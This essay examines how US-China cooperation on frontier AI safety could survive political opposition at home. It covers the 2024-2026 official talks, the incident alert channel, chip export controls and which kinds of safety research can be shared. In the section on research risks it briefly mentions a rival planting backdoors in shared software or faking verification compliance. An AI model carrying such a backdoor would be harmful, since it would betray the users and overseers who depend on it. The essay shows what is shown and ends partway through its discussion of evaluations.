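# How AI cooperation between rival states could survive opposition at home

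## The political problem and where US-China AI cooperation stands

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, almost all American or Chinese, build them with very large computing resources. The two governments compete over the technology, but since 2024 they have also held official talks about its dangers, including accidents, misuse by criminals, weapons that fire without a human decision, and systems that their makers can no longer control. Some researchers and company heads want much more cooperation, including shared safety research, checks that each country is keeping its promises, and even a joint project to build advanced AI.

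Any government that cooperates with a rival on AI will be accused at home of giving away an advantage. The accusation is most damaging in the leading state, which has the most to give away. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the American side of the talks, speaks of "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", and President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would catch up, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). Cooperation is politically survivable if a government can adopt it and it then outlasts its first scandal and a change of government. Very little US-China cooperation on AI has got far enough to be tested in this way.

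### Why a deal that helps both states can fail at home

Suppose American and Chinese engineers exchange a test that catches a dangerous flaw in a new model, and the model's maker fixes it. The public never sees the accident that was prevented, and the benefit is spread thinly across everyone in both countries. But the exchange itself is easy to attack, because a senator can read its date, its participants and its Chinese recipient aloud at a hearing.

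In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. This problem is especially bad for safety cooperation because its successes are invisible.

Rivalry adds a further difficulty. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), wrote the value of a deal to a state as

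$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

where $V$ is the state's own gain, $W$ is its partner's gain, and $k$ measures how much the state minds its partner pulling ahead. Take invented numbers: the United States gains 4 and China gains 6. Both are better off, yet the deal has negative value for Washington as soon as $k$ exceeds 2. Now suppose that the American public can see only 1 of its own 4 units, because the rest consists of accidents avoided, while it sees all 6 of China's. The same deal looks bad at any $k$ above 0.2. A government can therefore be right about the deal and still lose the argument without anyone being especially hawkish.

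Supporters of cooperation respond that the United States shares some of the benefit when Chinese AI becomes safer, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory can hurt Americans. This holds as long as the safety work does not also make Chinese models more powerful, and whether it does depends on the kind of work.

Chip sales show how much it matters who benefits. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said in November that China could still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under license. A chip of that class directly increases what a Chinese company can train, which an emergency telephone line does not. But Nvidia earns revenue from the chip and can lobby for its sale, while the telephone line has no comparable backer.

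### Three tests, and the people who can stop a deal

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described negotiators as playing at two tables, one with the foreign government and one with their own country. He called all the agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. His model is built around ratification, which happens once, but an AI arrangement has to win approval repeatedly as the technology and the people in office change, so it makes sense to split the question into three tests.

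A measure passes the test of adoption if a president can bring it into force, given everyone who must agree to it or at least not object. A president can set up a hotline with little more than an executive decision but needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate for a treaty.

The test of the first scandal is what happens when a public event, such as a spy case, a stolen model or a broken promise, makes the cooperation look naive. The event has to involve China, but it need not have anything to do with the cooperation.

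A deal passes the test of a change of government if a successor who owes nothing to it, and who may have campaigned against it, keeps it going. Features that help a deal pass one test can make it harder to pass another. A quiet arrangement between a few officials is easy to adopt, but nobody else has a stake in defending it when trouble comes, and the next president can drop it without a vote. A law takes far longer to pass but is also harder to repeal.

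Several groups can make a deal fail. Members of the president's own party can oppose it, which hurts more than attacks from the other party because nobody can dismiss them as partisan. Congress can withhold money, forbid an agency to take part, or call officials to testify. Voters rarely follow the details, but they can punish a party for looking weak on China. The companies own the models, so they can refuse to hand over what a government has promised. They also disagree among themselves. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council in September for shared rules and incident reporting, while other parts of the industry did not support them.

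Agencies can also block a deal, or at least damage it. The Treasury leads the talks with China, while the Commerce Department writes the export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad. On November 16, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Commerce tightened those limits and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne reported that Bessent tried to play down a disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the chip rules.

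A case in autumn 2026 came close to a real trial of the scandal test. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Huang had attended both earlier Trump-Xi summits that year. He resigned shortly before the third, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The leaders met anyway, and Bessent said they did not discuss the affair.

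This is weak evidence of resilience, because the scandal concerned a chip company and the AI talks had not yet transferred anything that anyone could call a loss. A spy case inside a joint research program would be a much harder test.

### Four levels of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI" covers activities with very different political prices. It helps to separate them by what passes from one country to the other.

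1. Talking and warning. Officials or experts exchange views on risks, and each side can alert the other to a serious incident. What crosses the border is news that something has happened.
2. Exchanging safety methods. Each country does its own work and passes on some of the results, for instance how it tests a model before release.
3. Joint research. Scientists from both countries work on the same problem together. Besides results they pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody can write down fully and that travels mainly through people working side by side.
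4. Pooled development. The two states put computing power, staff or models into a common effort to build advanced AI. At this level capability sharing, meaning the transfer of anything that makes the rival's AI more powerful, is part of the plan.

Opposition rises with each level of cooperation because opponents can point to a larger transfer, and the government would find it harder to reverse. Either side can stop answering a hotline at any time, but it can't take back what the other side's engineers learned in two years of shared laboratory work.

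Even talks draw objections at home, though different ones. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). His worry was about who makes the rules, so showing that a hotline gives away no technology would not answer it.

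Much of the US-China discussion of AI happens outside government. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities between American and Chinese experts on the dangers of AI. Diplomats call such meetings Track Two. They carry almost no political risk because no official has to defend them, but for the same reason they don't bind anyone.

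### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open a government channel on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

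The Biden period did produce one shared statement. Meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The statement provided no way to check compliance and required neither military to give up anything it was known to want.

The process then lapsed. When the two governments returned to the subject in September 2026, China's commerce ministry described the talks as their first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reported, although the Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier. Whatever the reason for the ministry's wording, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, so it clearly failed the third test.

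Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026 restarted top-level contact. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that it was probably the first of four meetings that year and that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. The leaders adopted a slogan, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and a commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in strategic competition. Both readings fit what followed, since the specific AI arrangements date from September.

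On the weekend of September 19 and 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xi arrived in Washington on September 23. The next morning, Trump wrote in a post about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said China held the same position. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

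Both governments published the result at the end of the visit, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. According to both, the countries established a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents (the incident alert channel). The differences are small. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese text has it "in" November. The White House also announced that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

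The channel is the most concrete product of three years of talks, but it still lacks detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's New York proposal had set a threshold, which was a possible effect on national security, but the published wording has none. Leaving it out may have made it easier to agree, but it also lets each government decide later that its own embarrassing accident was not an "incident".

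ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also announced a separate agreement from the same summit, to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces. The ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

On November 10, before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue, in which the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release. This would extend cooperation beyond talks and warnings to exchanging safety methods. So far it is an American official's expectation, and the September texts do not include it.

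Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They again took different positions in public, with Trump warning that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi asking for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

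If the pledge holds, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but there are reasons for caution. Bessent's wording shifted within a single sentence from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", which are very different promises. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. The Chinese account also has a different emphasis. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, while the agency's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), presents human control of AI as something Xi said both countries should ensure.

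It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November exchange. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but his reported remarks afterwards covered the military understanding, chips and trade. Trade talks have made more visible progress. The Board of Trade, which the same summits created to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's commerce ministry announced it.

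A fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), from the Russian agency RIA Novosti, reported on December 5 that Trump had said Xi would attend. The issues left over from Shenzhen were mainly commercial: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027. Any AI result would probably have to come from the two leaders rather than the G20 as a body, because Washington had asked the group to leave AI ungoverned. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) had also reported in July that the United States was stripping down the agenda.

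Official cooperation so far consists of talking and warning, with an announced wish to exchange testing methods. The two governments have adopted a channel but haven't decided what it will cover. Whether it can survive a change of administration in the White House won't be tested for some time, but Congress is already changing. Republicans lost ground in the November midterms, and a new Congress sits from January. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted politics in Washington, along with the chip curbs, among the threats to the détente.

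### Four features of AI that complicate the lessons of history

Rival states have cooperated on dangerous technology before, in nuclear weapons, space and biology. Those cases are the best evidence on what kinds of cooperation survive opposition at home, but AI differs from most of them in four ways that directly affect the domestic politics.

Private companies own AI technology, whereas the American and Soviet governments controlled the warheads they bargained over during the Cold War. When an American president promises to share a testing method or report an accident, the method or information is held by a company with its own lawyers, customers and trade secrets. The government needs either the company's consent or a law that requires the company to cooperate.

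AI can also be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file has the model. A state that lends a rival a centrifuge can in principle ask for it back, but nobody can take back a copied file, or a training technique once a competent engineer has heard it. A promise that a concession is reversible therefore needs more scrutiny for AI than it did for hardware.

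AI capabilities change within months. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tracks a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's tasks are mostly software work. The time horizon has been doubling within months. If it doubled every three and a half months, for example, it would grow more than tenfold in a year. It would grow by roughly two thirds between the September agreement on the incident channel and the Miami summit, which are less than three months apart. If negotiators spend two years defining a dangerous model, their definition will probably be long out of date by the time they finish. Safety knowledge that looks harmless when an agreement is signed may not look harmless a year later.

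Finally, AI development is hard for outsiders to observe. Satellites can photograph data centers, just as they can missile silos, and the research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the computing capacity of large data centers. These estimates give a rough idea of the lead in computing power that American opponents of cooperation want to protect. But outsiders cannot tell from a building's size and power supply which model is training inside, what that model can do, or whether its makers have kept a promise about it.

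## Presenting cooperation as safety work rather than capability sharing

Few people outside the AI companies can see what a technical exchange with China passes on, so the argument at home is largely about how to describe it. Supporters usually want to call it safety work. Strictly defined, safety-only cooperation is joint work limited to preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control, with no intended gain in what either side's AI can do. But people can keep using the label after the work has gone beyond those limits. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program of 1953, an early case of presenting technical cooperation as peaceful, gave other countries real nuclear technology.

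### What a description changes

Suppose American and Chinese specialists spend a week trying to provoke dangerous behavior from a new American model, then compare notes. If the public thinks of this as a testing exchange, opponents can point only to the small harm that China has learned some ways of finding flaws. But if a critic persuades people to call it Chinese access to an American frontier model, it looks as if the country is giving away its most valuable technology.

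How cooperation is described also determines which agencies and committees handle it. Trade talks go to the Treasury and the US Trade Representative, and in Congress to the tax and trade committees. Anything that counts as an export goes to the Commerce Department, whose controls fall under the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A promise about weapons brings in the Pentagon and the Armed Services committees.

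The law can also change. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software was not a "release" of controlled technology, provided that no technology or source code changed hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In June 2026 it took the opposite view of remote access to certain AI models, so typing a question into a remote computer could now require a license. Also in June, the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. By July it had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The imaginary week of testing would be illegal without a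 license if it used a model under such an order.

The label "arms control" is a liability for a different reason. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 lets the executive bind the United States to militarily significant limits on its forces or weapons only by treaty or with new legislation. Officials who want to move quickly therefore have good reason to speak of channels, dialogues and understandings. When Bessent proposed incident notifications in September, he presented them as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

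### The descriptions used in 2026

Bessent supplied most of the terms the American side used, and they changed during the year. On May 14, while Trump was in Beijing, he told CNBC that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said the two countries could talk because "we are in the lead".

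This reasoning preempts the charge of weakness, but it depends on an American lead that could disappear. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March, although American private investment was some 23 times larger. If a Chinese model took first place, voters who had accepted Bessent's reasoning would have reason to think the talks should stop.

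In the same interview, Bessent said the two governments would work out best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". Mythos had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use such a model to attack the financial system. The Fudan commentators noted that this focus moved the subject away from military rivalry and toward a threat both governments could acknowledge.

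The common enemy is only part of the danger, though. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach had already pointed out that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, also have military or intelligence value, and neither government is likely to give them up. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) lists several of these uses. Bessent himself weakened the common-enemy argument on November 20 when, according to AsiaOne, he described American leadership as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

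By July, former US officials were giving a more hard-nosed reason for talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argues that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The United States would then be collecting information instead of giving it away. But Chinese officials can read this argument too, and their delegates can learn from the same meetings.

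Bessent and Trump also spoke of "guardrails" in May. Trump said on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed possibly working on them together. By September he had turned against the idea. He told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Yet Bessent had just proposed the incident alert channel to China, and the White House announced it by the end of the week.

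Roytburg took this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. The two could still be consistent, since a guardrail would restrain American companies, whereas a channel only carries messages. Trump's supporters may also have accepted the channel more easily after hearing him reject every kind of control. But he spent the week of the agreement arguing against restraint, so people who later have to defend the channel will find little in his words to help them.

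The White House's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", also describes the technology. Researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for AI in general.

Part of the appeal of the term "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is probably partisan. "AI safety" is a phrase from the Biden years, and Trump's Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute in 2025. Trump can claim "Super Intelligence Dialogue" as his own. But the term doesn't distinguish safety from capability, so a voter who hears it could reasonably think that the two countries are building super intelligence together.

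Bessent spoke more cautiously in November. On November 10 he said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to a syndicated report on ChinaTechNews.com. Ten days later, defending the understanding on military decisions, he said that agreeing a human must be involved before any major operation had "nothing to do with competition." That description fits the pledge well, because neither side hands anything over. It would fit an exchange of testing methods less well, because companies also use tests to improve their products.

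Chinese officials describe the same talks as recognition of China's standing. On September 28, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as part of a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The same day, the commerce ministry listed it among ten results of trade talks, alongside tariff cuts and coal. According to Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026), the AI dialogue falls under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, with He Lifeng and Bessent in charge. This makes the dialogue harder to present as safety work, because trade negotiators expect something in return for what they give.

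### Chips for safety

Beijing would most like access to chips in return for cooperating. In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Such a deal would turn safety-only cooperation into capability sharing, which is what its opponents say it already is.

Chinese negotiators have repeatedly brought up the controls. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegates wanted them lifted, while the American technical experts had come to discuss extreme risks, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Xi again made looser controls one of his main requests in September 2026. If Washington regards China as a partner against common dangers, Chinese officials can ask why it works so hard to hold Chinese AI back. The Fudan commentators call chips the most consequential test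 of sincerity in the AI dialogue and the easiest to verify, since it is easier to see whether a shipment arrives than to check a safety promise. Other countries share China's suspicion. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new international AI organization, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology.

Washington has also bargained with export controls. In November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, it suspended for a year its new Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already subject to them (International Trade Insights, 2025). In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the H200 chip case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). By the May summit it had reportedly cleared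 around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. These approvals potentially covered about 750,000 chips, a far larger transfer of capability than anyone has proposed in the safety talks, and they went ahead as ordinary commerce, with a share of the revenue for the US government.

American analysts who favor the talks want chips kept out of them. Singer argues that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety in 2026, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander go further, arguing that the dialogue should not be a negotiation at all. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country shares what it has learned and adopts a safety measure only if it finds the measure useful for itself. They offer the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model because neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's.

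There is another argument against offering China chips in exchange for safety measures. If a measure already serves China's interests, the United States would be rewarding China for something it should do anyway. If it does not, China has a reason to drop the measure once the chips are installed.

Grieco's formula shows what the bargain does to the politics. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an exchange of safety methods is worth 3 to each country. There is no gap in gains, so the deal is worth 3 to Washington however much it minds China pulling ahead. Now add a chip sale worth 1 to the United States and 5 to China. The package is worth

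$$U = 4 - k(8 - 4) = 4 - 4k$$

which is less than the safety exchange alone as soon as $k$ exceeds 0.25, and negative once $k$ exceeds 1. The chip sale is profitable for both countries, and adding it can still sink the deal.

The case for linking the two issues is that Washington may have little else that Beijing wants. China would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, but a great deal by accepting inspections or limits on its best models. Putnam's work on two-level bargaining suggests that linking issues can make possible agreements that neither issue would support alone. It is less clear that Beijing still wants American chips enough to bargain for them. Bessent said in November that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that China's authorities would rather accept a temporary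 gap in performance than depend permanently on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

The American side also has to respect this separation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that the talks should stick to safety. But he also hopes they will lead to agreements that constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this amounts to arms control, and that safety talks should not become a second set of export controls. They are probably right about the effect on Beijing, which has little reason to join safety-only talks meant to slow it down.

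### Keeping chips out, then tightening the rules

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that September's talks in New York excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Bessent could therefore propose the alert channel without offering a chip concession for senators to criticize. China accepted within the week, so relief from chip controls was evidently not a condition for a channel this modest. It is hard to tell whether Beijing saw the tariff cuts from the same round of talks as compensation.

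The Nvidia scandal then made chips a central political issue in Washington. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, called for a complete ban on selling advanced semiconductors there. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill already included measures to give Congress power over advanced chip exports, make companies track their chips, and press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. MacCarthy reported that Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, supported the measures and that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, apparently did too.

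The administration acted before Congress did. Its November 16 rule requires suppliers to get a license for any data center in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. That is roughly 750 H200 chips, which score a little under 16,000 each. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

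*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had already proposed the idea in a 2025 bill on remote access, which the House passed.

Commerce issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. So the Treasury, Bessent's department, was drafting a restriction on Chinese computing power while it prepared to discuss AI risks with China. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote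 Access* (2026).

This helped at home, because anyone who accused Bessent of going soft on China had to explain why the Treasury had just closed a route to American chips. The measures before Congress targeted chips and equipment and left the AI dialogue alone, which is some evidence that the separation worked. The evidence is weak because the dialogue was so small that few people had a reason to attack it, and because the scandal might have forced a new chip rule even without talks to protect.

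The effect on Beijing is also uncertain. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had ended what little hope there was for AI safety cooperation, while MacCarthy expected the talks to continue. The summit went ahead and produced the military understanding, so MacCarthy has been more accurate so far, unless the promised November exchange never took place.

### Experiments on wording

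The way a deal with a rival is described can affect how people judge it. Late in the Cold War, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked passers-by in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. The terms were always the same, but the researchers varied the plan's supposed author. When they named President Reagan, 90 percent thought the plan favored the United States or treated both sides equally. The figure was 80 percent for a group of unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

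That is a difference of 46 percentage points between deals with identical terms. The figure comes from a street survey in one region and concerns who proposed a deal, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how much the word "safety" affects support. But it suggests that Bessent gained something by making the alert channel an American proposal.

David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber isolated the effect of a label more cleanly in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010), though their study did not involve a rival state. They asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products, one of which carried a surcharge for its carbon emissions. Some participants read that the surcharge was a tax, and others read that it was an offset. The wording changed the choices of Republicans and independents but not those of Democrats. If AI cooperation works the same way, calling it safety work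 will matter most to people who already dislike the idea of sharing capabilities, namely those most worried about China.

"Both sides gain" may be a poor slogan for people who see dealings between countries as a contest. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim varied which countries gained or lost from a trade policy. Some Americans who saw trade as a contest preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner over one that helped both.

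A survey on AI itself is more encouraging for supporters of cooperation. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China on the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. They expected people to treat the two statements as opposites, but the answers were almost uncorrelated. Many Americans may therefore see no contradiction in a government that restricts chips and opens a safety channel at the same time. However, the survey is old, and it measured attitudes toward general statements, not toward one agreement under different labels.

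In a real dispute, opponents offer their own description within hours. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), found that the strength of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. Calling the cooperation safety work at every summit will not help Bessent much if his critics have a stronger argument about what China received.

### Honesty, and opponents who ignore the label

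A serious objection to the "safety" label is that it may work by misleading people. Voters can only consent to what they know about, and "safety" sounds harmless even when an exchange gives Chinese engineers something useful. If officials choose the word because it attracts less scrutiny, they are avoiding a debate that the public is entitled to have, even if they mean well.

A better answer is to let others check whether the exchanges are safety work. The government can publish what each exchange covers and excludes. Singer, for example, proposes that the two sides could discuss how to organize teams that attack a model to find its flaws, but not the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Some incident reports will have to stay secret, but officials can brief the relevant committees on them in private. Officials should also admit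 that some capability spillover is possible and explain why they think the exchange is worth it. This is less reassuring than a promise that China will gain nothing, but a single counterexample would not discredit it.

Publication would not satisfy everyone. Some opponents will call any cooperation a transfer, and others object on different grounds, as Kratsios did when he warned about global governance. The safety label won't persuade these opponents, but a president only needs it to give enough undecided members of Congress, and some hawks, a reason not to join them. McGuire is one such hawk, since he wants stricter chip controls and also supports safety talks. He would find it much harder to defend talks in which chips were up for negotiation.

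### How the label could fail

A cooperation package is very hard to adopt if it includes something that people already regard as capability. A Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Chinese institutions could use such a model to find and repair flaws in their own software, which is safety work by any ordinary definition. Even so, the analyst Paul Triolo calls this kind of access "politically radioactive" in the United States, and MacCarthy and Schonander want it off the agenda. The safety label would also fail at the adoption stage if government lawyers decided that an exchange was an export or a limit on weapons, because officials would then need licenses or votes they had hoped to avoid.

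A scandal would be most damaging if investigators could trace a Chinese advance to the safety work itself. If a Chinese company released a much stronger model, and a leaked email showed that one of its engineers had learned a key technique at a joint testing workshop, officials who had promised that nothing of value would cross the border would have no defense. The Nvidia affair did not test the safety label in this way. Cooperation could also lose support if China had a serious AI accident and did not use the alert channel, because critics would ask what safety the United States had received in return for its trust.

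The term "super intelligence" is so closely tied to Trump that a successor from either party may want to discard it, and could drop the dialogue too. The dialogue would need enough support inside the government to survive a change of name. It also depends on the trade-talks mechanism led by Bessent and He Lifeng, so a collapse of the tariff truce could end it before anyone in Washington had decided whether the safety work was worth keeping.

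## Which safety knowledge can be shared without strengthening the rival

Calling these exchanges safety work is defensible only if they don't make Chinese models more capable. That depends on the kind of knowledge shared. An American engineer can explain how her company reports accidents while revealing almost nothing about how it builds models. But if she explains how the company trained a model to stop making things up, she may also be teaching Chinese developers how to build a better model.

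### Four risks in four kinds of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sorts safety research by four risks a state takes when it does the work with a rival.

Joint research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones, because some safety techniques also improve performance or make companies more willing to deploy a model. It could give the rival's researchers results, knowledge or computing power that they lacked. It could also expose sensitive information outside AI. For instance, to estimate what an AI hacker could do to the American power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weak points. Finally, joint research could let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret function that only its author knows about) in software that both sides use.

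The paper considers these risks in four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are ways to confirm a claim about an AI system. Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is shared software or computing power for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
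|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model | Low if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, if inspectors see chips or security systems | A partner could plant a backdoor and fake compliance |
| Protocols | Little, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable, if they stay off security topics | No access to AI systems, but states can bend standards to their advantage |
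| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools have many uses | Harder to hide on a shared system | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, planted backdoors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers chase a test score | Real, through tricks that draw out a model's best performance | Real for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge | Small for joint test questions, larger for access to models |

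Sharing knowledge about verification and protocols is least likely to strengthen the rival. Verification confirms something a state has already claimed. Suppose an American company says it trained a model on a certain dataset. An inspector who checks the claim against a dataset both sides already have will learn only whether it is true, whereas one who asks what data the company used will learn something new. Protocols put into writing what both sides already understand, so nobody has to reveal a new technique.

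Evaluations are harder to share safely because testers who want to know the worst a model could do have to find ways to get the most out of it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent by adding the words "Let's think step by step." A Chinese tester who learned an equally effective unpublished trick at a joint exercise could put it into a product the next day.

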